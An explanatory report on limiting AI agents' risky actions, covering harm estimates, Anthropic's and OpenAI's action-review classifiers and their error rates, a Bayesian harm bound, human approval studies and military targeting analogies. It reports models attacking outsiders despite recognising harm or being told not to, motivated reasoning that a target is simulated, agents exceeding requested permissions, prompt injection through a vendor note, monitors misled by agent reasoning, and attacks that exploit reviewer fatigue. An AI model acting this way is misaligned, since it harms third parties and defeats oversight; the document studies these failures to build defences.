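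It took about four pieces of extra information, on average, before Mythos 5 described the attack as harmful and out of scope more often than not. Even with all 16, it went on to attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section to the summary that explicitly told it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. Limits on a task would normally come from the user or the developer instead, and a model might follow those more reliably.

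Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that an attack would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, possibly in part because it more often suspected that it was in an alignment test. But when Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

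An agent's stated estimate therefore may not determine what it does, which is a strong reason not to let the agent enforce its own limit. With the edited summaries, a separate program that blocked every action Mythos 5 labeled harmful would probably have prevented most of the attacks. But with the original summary, Mythos 5 usually didn't label the attack harmful, so the program would have allowed it.

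Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of invalid argument in the models' answers, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers use such files too. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

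The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that the motive is to complete the task, though they say their evidence for the cause is indirect. In its own incidents, Anthropic found "biased reasoning", in which Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet.

Mythos 5 also described the maintainer as simulated more often as the task went on. A company that relies on an agent's own estimate of harm should therefore probably ask for it early, or ask a copy of the model that hasn't spent hours on the task. It should also require an estimate every time, because in the runs where models attacked, they mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in their reasoning only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model.

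In a broader test of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 took an attack on an outsider to its final stage in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 8% or less. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because 89% of its runs included a statement that the tool results were fabricated. When Mythos 5 held back, its stated reasons were mostly practical obstacles rather than the harm. Newer Claude models rarely or never completed an attack, but they were also more likely to suspect an alignment test, so their judgment may have improved less than the figures suggest. The study covers only hacking challenges, and agents doing other work, such as tidying a server, may behave quite differently.

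### A separate classifier

A company can instead give the job to a second model that has no task to finish. Trębacz and colleagues say that an agent optimized to complete the user's task is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle, while a reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run. Claude Code's auto mode uses a reviewer of this type, a classifier that allows or blocks actions. Anthropic sorts the agent's actions into three tiers to determine which ones the classifier sees:

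1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, run without review. So do actions that the user has chosen always to allow, though auto mode suspends rules so broad that they would permit almost any command.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because the user can check them with version control, software that records each change.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including other commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

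The classifier first applies a fast yes-or-no filter, which is instructed to block the action if in doubt. If the filter flags the action, the classifier looks at the same material again and reasons through the case before deciding. Anthropic instructs it to judge what an action would do, whatever the command looks like. For example, if the agent writes and runs a script, the classifier has to evaluate the script's contents. In one case that Anthropic describes, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the classifier detected that Claude was trying to assign a role with full administrative control instead.

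The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands and requests it issues. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. The Mythos 5 findings support this choice. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in a similar incident at Anthropic, one of the company's monitors would probably have missed the model's behavior because the model's invalid reasoning would have seemed to justify it.

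Anthropic also removes tool results from the classifier's input, since attackers can plant instructions in web pages and files. This leaves the classifier without some useful information. For example, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's identifier or made it up.

In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates for the fast filter alone and for both steps together.

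| Test | Fast filter alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions: share blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions: share missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data: share missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoned check reduces blocked ordinary actions from about 850 to 40, but it lets through about five more of the 52 overeager ones. Those 52 came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate is wide, from about 9% to 30%.

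In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to a force-push, but the classifier might treat the request as permission. It might also treat approval of one action as approval of a later, similar one. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions, but every rewrite made the classifier worse overall.

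The classifier must give a single yes or no based on both how harmful an action is and whether the user agreed to it. An estimator that judged only the harm would have escalated the force-push, whatever the user had said about cleaning up. But it would also have interrupted users over risky actions they had requested. Anthropic saw this with a version of the classifier that read only the tool calls. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some that users had clearly asked for.

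Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about what an action will affect. The classifier now gets the destination's status (public, private or trusted) before the agent uploads code, and the current state of the files before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported a test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Changes to the classifier reduced the share of attacks it missed from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% isn't the miss rate in ordinary use. In a separate experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands, far more than human reviewers did.

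Anthropic also commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The classifier accounts for little of this result, since only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks off.

*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test, reports far more errors. It used deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the user's goal was clear but the exact target or the acceptable risk was not. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 115 of 142 risky actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 safe ones (20%). It missed so many partly because many actions never reached the classifier. BestHub counts 93 edits to project files, which auto mode allows without review, and the totals imply that 51 of them were risky. The classifier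 also missed 70% of the risky actions that did reach it.

These tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so the 81% is weak evidence of what happens in everyday use. A language model also labeled which actions were risky, with some human checking. Still, the result is consistent with Anthropic's own diagnosis, because vague instructions make it harder to tell what the user has consented to.

OpenAI's counterpart, Auto-review, handles Codex's requests to act outside the sandbox. OpenAI designed it to block actions such as sending secrets to untrusted destinations and causing irreversible damage. The reviewing agent considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. Trębacz and colleagues report that it denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. The resulting miss rate of about 10% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, which comes from real cases.

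Auto-review also denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases in three categories. Including other categories, such as destructive deletions, lowers the rate to 90.2%. OpenAI's researchers say that Auto-review allowed most of the extra cases because it rated them as not serious enough, and that they often agreed with the rating. A yes-or-no decision doesn't show that the dispute in those cases is about where the limit should be.

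In the Trajectory Labs test, Auto-review cut the success rate of attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% with full access to 5.8%. OpenAI released a new version shortly before Anthropic published these figures, so they may be out of date. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review can't guarantee security. Testers misled it into approving some commands, and it doesn't review what Codex does inside the sandbox.

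### A cautious Bayesian bound

An estimator may be unsure how harmful an action is because several explanations fit the evidence. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a way to use that uncertainty. They describe a committee of wise people, each with a theory about the world that fits the data equally well. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' forecasts, it may underestimate the harm when the correct member is in the minority. It can avoid this by using the most worried member's forecast, which is always at least as high as the correct member's.

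Real theories aren't all equally plausible, and some far-fetched theory will predict disaster from almost any action. So the estimator gives each theory a prior probability, which is its probability before any evidence, and updates it with Bayes' rule:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory)

The system then ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The harm estimate is the highest probability of harm under any remaining theory, and the system rejects the action if this estimate exceeds the threshold.

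Suppose the storage agent wants to delete the shared database, and the company accepts at most a 20% probability of harm.

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Probability of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the database | 70% | 1% |
| One team uses it for an annual report | 25% | 30% |
| The billing system depends on it | 5% | 90% |

The average probability of harm, weighted by each theory's probability, is 12.7%, so an estimator that used this average would allow the deletion. With α at 0.1, the annual-report theory stays because 25% is more than a tenth of 95%, but the billing theory is dropped because 5% is less than a tenth of 100%. The estimate is then 30%, and the system rejects the deletion.

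Lowering α to 0.04 also keeps the billing theory and raises the estimate to 90%. Raising α to 0.5 leaves only the theory that nobody uses the database and gives an estimate of 1%, well below the average. The method is therefore cautious only if α is small.

Bengio and colleagues prove how small it has to be. Let P(i*) be the prior probability of the true theory, and δ the chance of failure that the principal will accept. If

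α < δ × P(i*)

then with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(harm | true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | theory) among the theories that remain

at every step and for every action the agent might consider. The proof assumes a list of theories, possibly infinite but countable, that includes the true one with a prior probability above zero. The observations don't have to be independent of each other, which is important because an agent's actions affect what it sees next.

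A simpler version applies when the observations are independent and come from one fixed source, and no two theories are identical. It multiplies each theory's probability by the probability of harm that theory predicts, then takes its estimate from the theory with the highest product. For the database, that is the annual-report theory, which again gives 30%. With enough data, this estimate will be at least as high as the true probability of harm, but the result doesn't include a bound on how much data is needed.

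The condition can require a very small α. If the true theory has a prior probability, P(i*), of 1% and the principal accepts a 5% chance of failure, α must be below 0.0005. The system then has to consider theories with probabilities as low as about 1 in 2,000, and one of those may well predict disaster. The principal also may not know P(i*), since that would normally require knowing which theory is true.

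Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Ten hidden binary digits determined each lever's average reward, and all 1,024 possible combinations were equally likely at the start. The agent learned about the digits from the rewards and favored the levers that seemed to give the highest rewards. But if any single reward was too high, the machine exploded and the game ended. The researchers compare this to a company whose profits conflict with safety. A game also ended after 25 turns or if the safety check rejected all ten levers.

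The experiment included 10,000 games for each setting of α. When α was close to zero, the check rejected almost every lever, so there were few explosions but little reward. When α was close to 1, the check rarely rejected any, and explosions were frequent. Settings in between did about as well as averaging over the theories, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. Guaranteeing at most a 5% chance of failure would require an α below 0.05 ÷ 1,024, or about 0.00005, which is at the cautious end of the range.

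The simulation also showed why it isn't enough to count how often an estimate is too high. Even with a large α, the check overestimated the probability of an explosion more often than the guarantee required, but mostly for safer levers. For levers with a true 50% chance of exploding, the estimate was usually too low.

Perfect estimates did not make the agent safe either. The researchers included a check that "cheated" by using the true theory. Explosions were still common with a threshold of 10%, because an agent that takes a 10% risk on each of 25 turns has a 93% chance of at least one explosion. As with the agent that took 1,000 small risks, a better estimator can't stop the risks from adding up.

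Applying the bound to a real agent is much harder than applying it to a slot machine. A complete theory of a company's computers would be too large to work with, and the system would have to search for the worst plausible theory before every action. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to approximate these calculations, but then the estimator has to allow for the networks' errors, including loopholes that the agent may have learned to exploit. They also suggest having a mentor show the agent harmless behavior to limit excessive caution.

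The system also learns about harm only from records. As long as the records are accurate, a theory that predicts actual harm and one that predicts recorded harm fit the data equally well. With a small enough α, both are likely to remain on the list. If the theory about actual harm counts tampering with the records as harmful, the system could reject the first attempt to tamper.

A company could also apply the rule without doing the full calculation. Its classifier could list several reasons why nobody has opened the database for months, then base the estimate on the most worrying one that remains plausible given the evidence. But the mathematical guarantee would no longer apply, and the estimate could be far too low if the true reason wasn't on the list.

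## Sending risky actions to a human, and whether the human decides

If an action's estimated harm is above the agent's risk limit, the agent has to stop and ask a human. The company should decide beforehand who answers, what that person sees, what the agent does if no one answers, and how much an approval covers.

### Who approves, and what an approval covers

In the storage example, the engineer can approve an expected harm of up to $10,000, and anything above that goes to the head of engineering. In Claude Code, no one above the user approves individual actions, although an administrator can ban an action so that the user can't approve it. In auto mode, a classifier reviews most of the actions that need checking. Anthropic says a few kinds of request always go to the user, such as calls to outside tools whose makers require a person's consent.

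So the user approves work she asked for herself. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that she has to pursue her own goal while checking the agent's accuracy, judging the safety of each step and foreseeing the consequences. If she has a deadline, she also has a reason to say yes. For serious actions, a company can avoid this conflict by requiring approval from a second person. Similarly, Claude Code's classifier by default stops Claude from approving its own code changes or merging changes that no human has approved.

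If nobody answers, Claude Code usually drops the action. In unattended automated runs, it denies every action that needs approval unless the company has approved it in advance or set up another way to answer. It also denies an action if the classifier fails to return a verdict. This is sensible, because if the agent went ahead when nobody answered, the limit would only delay risky actions. But refusing can cause harm when the problem is urgent. If the company's server will run out of disk space within the hour, for example, an unanswered request could cause an outage. The company could name a deputy who receives the request after ten minutes, and let the agent do something reversible in the meantime, such as moving files to another disk.

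An approval can cover one action or many. When Claude Code asks about a command, the user can often choose "Yes, and don't ask again". Anthropic says this answer creates a permanent rule for the whole code repository, whereas a standing approval for file edits ends with the session. Claude Code offers a lasting approval only when the prompt can show everything the approval would allow. But a rule the user writes herself can be much broader than she realizes. If she permits a program that runs other programs, she also permits whatever it runs, including a command that deletes the folder.

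By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing approval for shell commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these approvals allowed any Python or Node program, which is practically the same as allowing everything.

An approval should also lapse if the action changes. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying each approval to the exact tool, file and recipient the reviewer saw, and checking again if any of them changes. A refusal can be more useful if it includes a reason. If a Claude Code user refuses an action with a comment, Claude receives the comment and continues working, but if she refuses without one, Claude normally stops.

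### What the approver sees

A typical Claude Code prompt shows a short description, such as "Run the test suite", then the command and the possible answers. That is enough for a test suite, but users often can't tell from a command what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31 cases, some of which were also among the 80, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a user who approves "python3 setup.py" approves whatever is in that script.

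Even a full description of the action can leave out the reason it is harmful. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report. When the agent asks to send the report to the auditor, the tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. The reviewer can see the problem only if she knows what went into the report several steps earlier.

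They tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Every volunteer decided on twelve requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
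| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

The last prompt shows the user's original restriction word for word, the exact file and recipient, and a plain description of the combined effect, which is that an attachment containing raw invoice data is about to go to the auditor. The description links to the recorded steps that support it, so the reviewer can check it. She then decides whether the action breaks the restriction.

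Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of arranging it better is uncertain. After adjustment, the last prompt reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ranges from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, the two prompts each led to 7 unsafe approvals out of 30. The statement also has to be right. The researchers' monitoring software detected 89.2% of violations in a separate test, and a reviewer would get no warning about the ones it missed.

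For the storage agent, a good prompt might read: "Permanently delete a database that belongs to another team. Nobody has opened it for months. There is no verified copy." The company might show the harm estimate only after the engineer has formed a first opinion. People are more likely to agree with an AI system's judgment if they see it before making their own, so a low estimate shown first could lead her to approve a dangerous deletion.

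A careful approver can still make a terrible decision if they don't know an important fact. In March 2017 a US general approved a strike on two snipers in a building in Mosul, Iraq. The bomb also set off explosives that ISIS had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days, and the general didn't know the civilians were inside. Defense Daily reports that the investigating officer concluded the general would have refused if he had known.

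### When asking is worth the cost

Asking takes time, and reviewers miss things, so some requests cost more than they save. Let p be the probability that an action causes harm, L the loss if it does, d the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops, and c the cost of a review. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, harmful actions still get through a fraction 1 − d of the time, so the total expected cost is p × (1 − d) × L + c. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

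p × d × L > c

Suppose L is $10,000 and c is $5, which pays for five minutes of the engineer's time at $60 an hour. A reviewer who stops 89% of harmful actions is worth asking if p is above 0.06%, but the threshold rises to 0.37% for a reviewer who stops only 13.6%. Anthropic measured these rates for auto mode and people, respectively, in a study described below. An automatic check also costs far less than $5, which lowers its threshold further.

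Dividing both sides by d gives p × L > c/d. The left side is the expected harm, so c/d is the natural risk limit if the cost of review is all that matters. That would be about $6 for the better reviewer and $37 for the worse one, so the storage company's limit of $500 looks much too high. Deleting the old backups had an expected harm of $400, so even a reviewer who stopped 13.6% of harmful deletions would save $54 on average, for $5 of her time.

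However, the formula leaves out harmless actions that the reviewer blocks by mistake. If she blocks a fraction f of them, at a cost of B each, asking is worthwhile only when

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × B

With the best prompt in the study by Hossain and colleagues, people stopped 75.8% of unsafe requests but also refused 14.2% of harmless ones. If each wrong refusal costs $50 in delayed work, wrong refusals add an average of about $7 per review, more than the review itself costs. For a possible loss of $10,000, this raises the threshold for asking a human from 0.07% to 0.16%.

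There was a 2% chance that somebody would need the backups, but the engineer may have no way to tell which sets will be needed. If she can't tell, she can stop most of the harmful deletions only by stopping most of the deletions, and the company keeps paying for storage it doesn't need. Review helps most when the reviewer knows something the agent doesn't, for example that the billing team uses the database once a year.

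### How many dangerous actions people stop

In August 2026 Anthropic published the largest of the experiments described here. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, in which they used Claude Code in a specially built test environment. In each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the test was about.

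People stopped the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a person had approved. People stopped only six that auto mode would have allowed, so adding a human check to auto mode would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If each check costs $5 and each harmful command that gets through causes a $10,000 loss, the human check would be worthwhile only if more than about 9% of commands were harmful.

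Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures for testers come from different people, and those who got through many prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had no files to lose, which probably made them less careful than someone whose own database was at stake. But people who know they are being evaluated may try harder than usual. Anthropic also makes the product that won the comparison. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it would still have let through 11% of these commands.

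Human reviewers did much better in other experiments. The volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues stopped 45% of unsafe requests with the plainest prompt. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the ones that went beyond their instructions.

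The most likely reason for the gap is how often the requests were unsafe. Half were unsafe in one study and seven of 18 in the other, so people had good reason to stay alert. Both studies also used short sessions, and Yan described each action in ordinary language. Anthropic's testers faced a single dangerous command among otherwise routine prompts. Most requests from real agents are harmless, so in this respect Anthropic's test was closer to ordinary use.

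Each request also makes later ones less safe, because the engineer's attention declines. A fall from 17% to 5% over 50 prompts is about a quarter of a percentage point per prompt. If ten more requests arrived that day, each with an expected harm of $2,000, one needless prompt beforehand would add about $48 of expected harm, nearly ten times the cost of the engineer's time.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this effect with 125 actions by coding agents. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action at first. After a set number of requests she tires, and each further request lowers her catch rate by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%. If she tires after 25 requests, sending her 64% of the actions lets 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% if she is sent all of them. If she tires after 50, the best share to send is 72%.

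Turan's model assumes that reviewers tire, so it follows directly that asking reviewers about fewer actions can be safer. Turan didn't test this on people. The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer catches everything, which looks optimistic because Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early on. But the model does show how an attacker could exploit fatigue. When the system sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, an attacker who hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones succeeded 40% of the time. When it sent only 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions.

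In real use, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, compared with 93% in Anthropic's earlier figures. But when Claude presents a plan for a whole task, they reject 39% of the plans. They may reject a plan because it is clumsy or not what they wanted, so the 39% doesn't measure how much harm they prevent, but it does show that users will say no when a question seems worth thinking about.

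Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. The agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

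This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety system flagged auto mode sessions more readily for minor problems, serious problems would make up a smaller share of the flagged auto mode sessions even if they were as common as in manual approval mode. Still, the comparison is evidence from real work, and it is consistent with the experiment.

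### When every request succeeds

Military commanders also approved nearly everything, according to Gersten, the retired colonel who helped run the air campaign against ISIS. When he expected a strike to exceed the casualty cut-off value, he first called his commander, MacFarland, who eventually told him to ask Central Command instead. Gersten then called its head, General Lloyd Austin, sometimes waking him at night, to ask for authority to risk, say, 15 civilian casualties. In Gersten's account in Defense Daily, Austin agreed "100 times out of 100" and told him to do what he thought best.

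There are reasons to think Austin's approvals were a formality. He had little time, probably knew less about the strike than Gersten did and, according to Gersten, never questioned a request. Gersten also says that Austin was handing the judgment of proportionality back to him.

But we would also expect Austin to approve every request if only good ones reached him. An officer who has to wake a general and say how many civilians are at risk will probably do so only for a strike he is ready to defend. He may cancel doubtful strikes himself or find a safer weapon. The need to ask can therefore prevent harm even if every request is approved. We can't tell how much harm it prevented without knowing how many strikes Gersten decided not to ask about, and he gives no figure.

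Approval rates alone can't distinguish between these two explanations. Suppose 1,000 requests include ten harmful ones, and a reviewer approves 970. Her 30 refusals could include all ten harmful requests or none of them. Anthropic's experiment avoids this problem because the researchers planted the dangerous command. No filter had removed it, and most people approved it.

For coding agents, both explanations are probably partly right. Claude seldom proposes anything destructive, so most prompts are harmless, which accounts for much of the 97%. But the user will probably approve a dangerous action when one does reach her. For the airstrikes, filtering seems more plausible, since asking took effort and let a superior judge the officer's decision. But an officer who has never been refused may gradually become less selective about what he requests.

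An officer who has to wake someone for approval may look for a safer plan first. An agent has no such reluctance to ask, so it has no reason to hold back a bad request unless its developer has trained or instructed it to look for a safer plan first. A company therefore can't rely on the need to ask to improve an agent's proposals.

### Making the human's decision count

One remedy is to ask people fewer, larger questions. The storage agent could present a single plan to delete the temporary files, keep one backup from each month, and archive the database. The engineer would approve or change the plan once, and the agent would ask again only if it needed to depart from the plan. Claude Code's plan mode works somewhat like this. After approving a plan, the user can still choose to review every edit or leave the individual actions to auto mode. Those actions still need some check, because a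 sensible plan can include a badly written delete command.

Reducing the number of questions isn't enough by itself. Yan had 35 participants write standing rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Prompts fell from 18 to 10.9 per person, but people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to decide most of the difficult cases one by one. Compared with people who reviewed everything, they approved more of the excessive actions they were asked about (67% vs. 40%) and blocked fewer excessive actions overall (about 40% vs. 59.6%). Yan assigned some of these participants to the group later and not at random, and it is unclear why they were more lenient. Writing the rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the danger.

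An automatic reviewer can take over the middle tier, leaving small risks to the agent and the largest to people. It matters whether the reviewer can block an action itself or only refer it to a person, because people often approve the actions they are sent. In another of Yan's groups, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven excessive ones. Participants still approved 46% of the excessive actions. Anthropic's testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that auto mode would have blocked, so if auto mode had only referred those commands to a person, most of them would have gone ahead. A warning from the classifier might have made the testers more careful, but neither study tested that.

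So a middle-tier reviewer should block by default and let the agent look for another way. People then need a way to correct the reviewer's mistakes. Claude Code lists recently blocked actions, and the user can approve one for another attempt. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems, and they will have more attention for this if the middle tier handles nearly everything else.

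Repeated blocks are a good reason to bring a person back. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user about each action again. Random mistakes would rarely trigger this, because auto mode wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions in Anthropic's test, and at that rate 20 mistaken blocks would take about 5,000 actions. So when auto mode pauses, either the classifier lacks some information about the company's systems, which Anthropic says is the usual cause, or the agent keeps trying to do something it shouldn't. The user has to find out which it is, but a single approval turns auto mode back on, so a tired user can skip that step.

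The company should also name one person who is responsible for the outcome. When several people share the job, each may assume that another has checked. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found this pattern among AI agents. They asked teams of nine Claude agents to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The goal of catching nearly every case conflicted with a target for keeping costs down. With the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team built the software than when a single agent did.

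Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished system on real data or to fix a danger they had noticed. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points across five models. Adding a written safety specification raised the gain to 32 points. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. Requiring them to report any safety concern to the project manager didn't reliably help either, perhaps because an agent that never tests the whole system has little to report.

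The results were less clear on a second task, building a news recommender, and all the agents were Claude models. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) reports some similar evidence about people, who were less inclined to accept a machine's wrong suggestions when researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. In the storage example, the responsible person could be the engineer who owns the database. She would need the authority to refuse an action and the time to check it, because otherwise the company would only have decided in advance whom to blame.

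Like Anthropic, a company could also measure how well its reviewers do by occasionally showing them a fake dangerous request that runs nothing if they approve it. This would give an estimate of d for the formula above, and reviewers who expect tests may pay more attention.

Finally, the company can start an agent with a low limit and raise it for a type of action once the agent has carried out enough of them safely. As a rough statistical rule, after n independent actions without harm, the company can be about 95% confident that the probability of harm per action is below 3/n. If the possible loss is $10,000, a $5 review that stops 13.6% of harmful actions is no longer worth its cost once that probability is below 0.37%. Showing that would take about 820 harmless actions. For a database worth $500,000, it would take about 41,000 harmless deletions, so the company should expect to keep asking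 a reviewer about those.

The record has to track outcomes rather than approvals, because otherwise an agent could be given more freedom just because users click yes by reflex. It also has to come from similar actions by the same model. A thousand safe deletions of temporary files are little evidence of how the agent will handle a database, and a new version of the model may make different mistakes. If the agent later causes harm, or the company changes the model, the limit should go back down until there is a new record.

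## Biased estimates and how to correct them

A reviewer can only help with the actions that reach her. If the harm estimate for an action is wrongly below the agent's limit, the agent goes ahead without asking her. This can happen without any cheating, most simply because the estimate leaves something out.

### What an estimate leaves out

Collateral damage estimation leaves out weapon malfunctions, unpredictable passers-by and secondary explosions, as when a bomb sets off a hidden weapons cache. The Joint Chiefs of Staff explain that nobody can consistently measure or predict such explosions. The method also assumes that analysts have identified the target correctly, but the Joint Chiefs state in a footnote to their 2015 instruction that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets.

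Figures from US Central Command also support this. McNeal reports in *Guest Post*, a summary of his research on US targeting, that civilian casualties occurred in under 1% of the pre-planned operations that followed the method. In 70% of the operations with civilian casualties, the military had failed to identify the target correctly, and in 22% a weapon had malfunctioned. Only 8% involved a conscious decision that the military advantage outweighed the harm. So 92% of the incidents came from failures that the casualty estimate assumes won't happen. McNeal considers the overall record remarkably good, but it can include only the casualties that the military knew about.

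An AI agent's estimator can make the same omission. In the storage example, deleting the temporary files had an expected harm of $2. Suppose there is also a 0.5% chance that the agent has the wrong folder and would delete the $500,000 database instead. That adds $2,500, so the action should go to the engineer. The $2 was accurate for temporary files, but it was too low for the action by a factor of more than a thousand. A better estimate would be

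expected harm = (1 − m) × harm if the target is right + m × harm if the target is wrong

where m is the probability that the agent has misidentified the target.

The US strike in Mosul on March 17, 2017, shows how far off a damage estimate can be. A general approved an attack on two snipers without knowing that civilians were in the building, and chose a 500-pound-class bomb with a delayed fuse. Isler (2017), the investigating officer, reports in *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident* that the bomb alone should have damaged no more than 16–20% of the structure, at the front of the second floor. But ISIS had stored explosives at the back that were more than four times as powerful as the bomb. The building collapsed, killing 101 civilians inside and four next door. Witnesses and media reports placed another 36 people there, but investigators couldn't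 establish what had happened to them.

Isler concluded that the general could not have predicted the civilians' presence. Iraqi soldiers had been watching the building and hadn't seen them enter, and ISIS had been forcing families out of the area. But documents obtained by Defense Daily show that Central Command was sent conflicting information before the strike about whether the risk to civilians was high. Nobody made even an informal damage estimate for the building just before the strike. The snipers were threatening Iraqi troops within 65 meters, and earlier observation had suggested that civilians were unlikely to be inside. John Emery, who has written about the ethics of such estimates, calls the strike negligent and says the planners assumed away a high probability of civilian casualties.

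Isler may be right that nobody could have foreseen 101 people in that building, but a planner can give some weight to the possibility that civilians are present without knowing that they are. For example, a 5% chance that 20 people are sheltering inside means that one person is at risk on average, not zero.

### Estimating who is in a building

Poor data can spoil an estimate even if it covers the right things. Kingsley (2024), in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, a New York Times investigation, describes how Israeli officers estimated the number of civilians in a building in Gaza when they had no better information. The reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials. The military had divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them a few city blocks in size. It compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each sector with prewar levels to estimate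 what share of the residents remained. Officers then typically assumed that every building had emptied at the same rate as its sector:

people in the building = prewar residents × share of the sector's residents still there

If half of a sector's residents had left, a building that used to house ten people would count as five.

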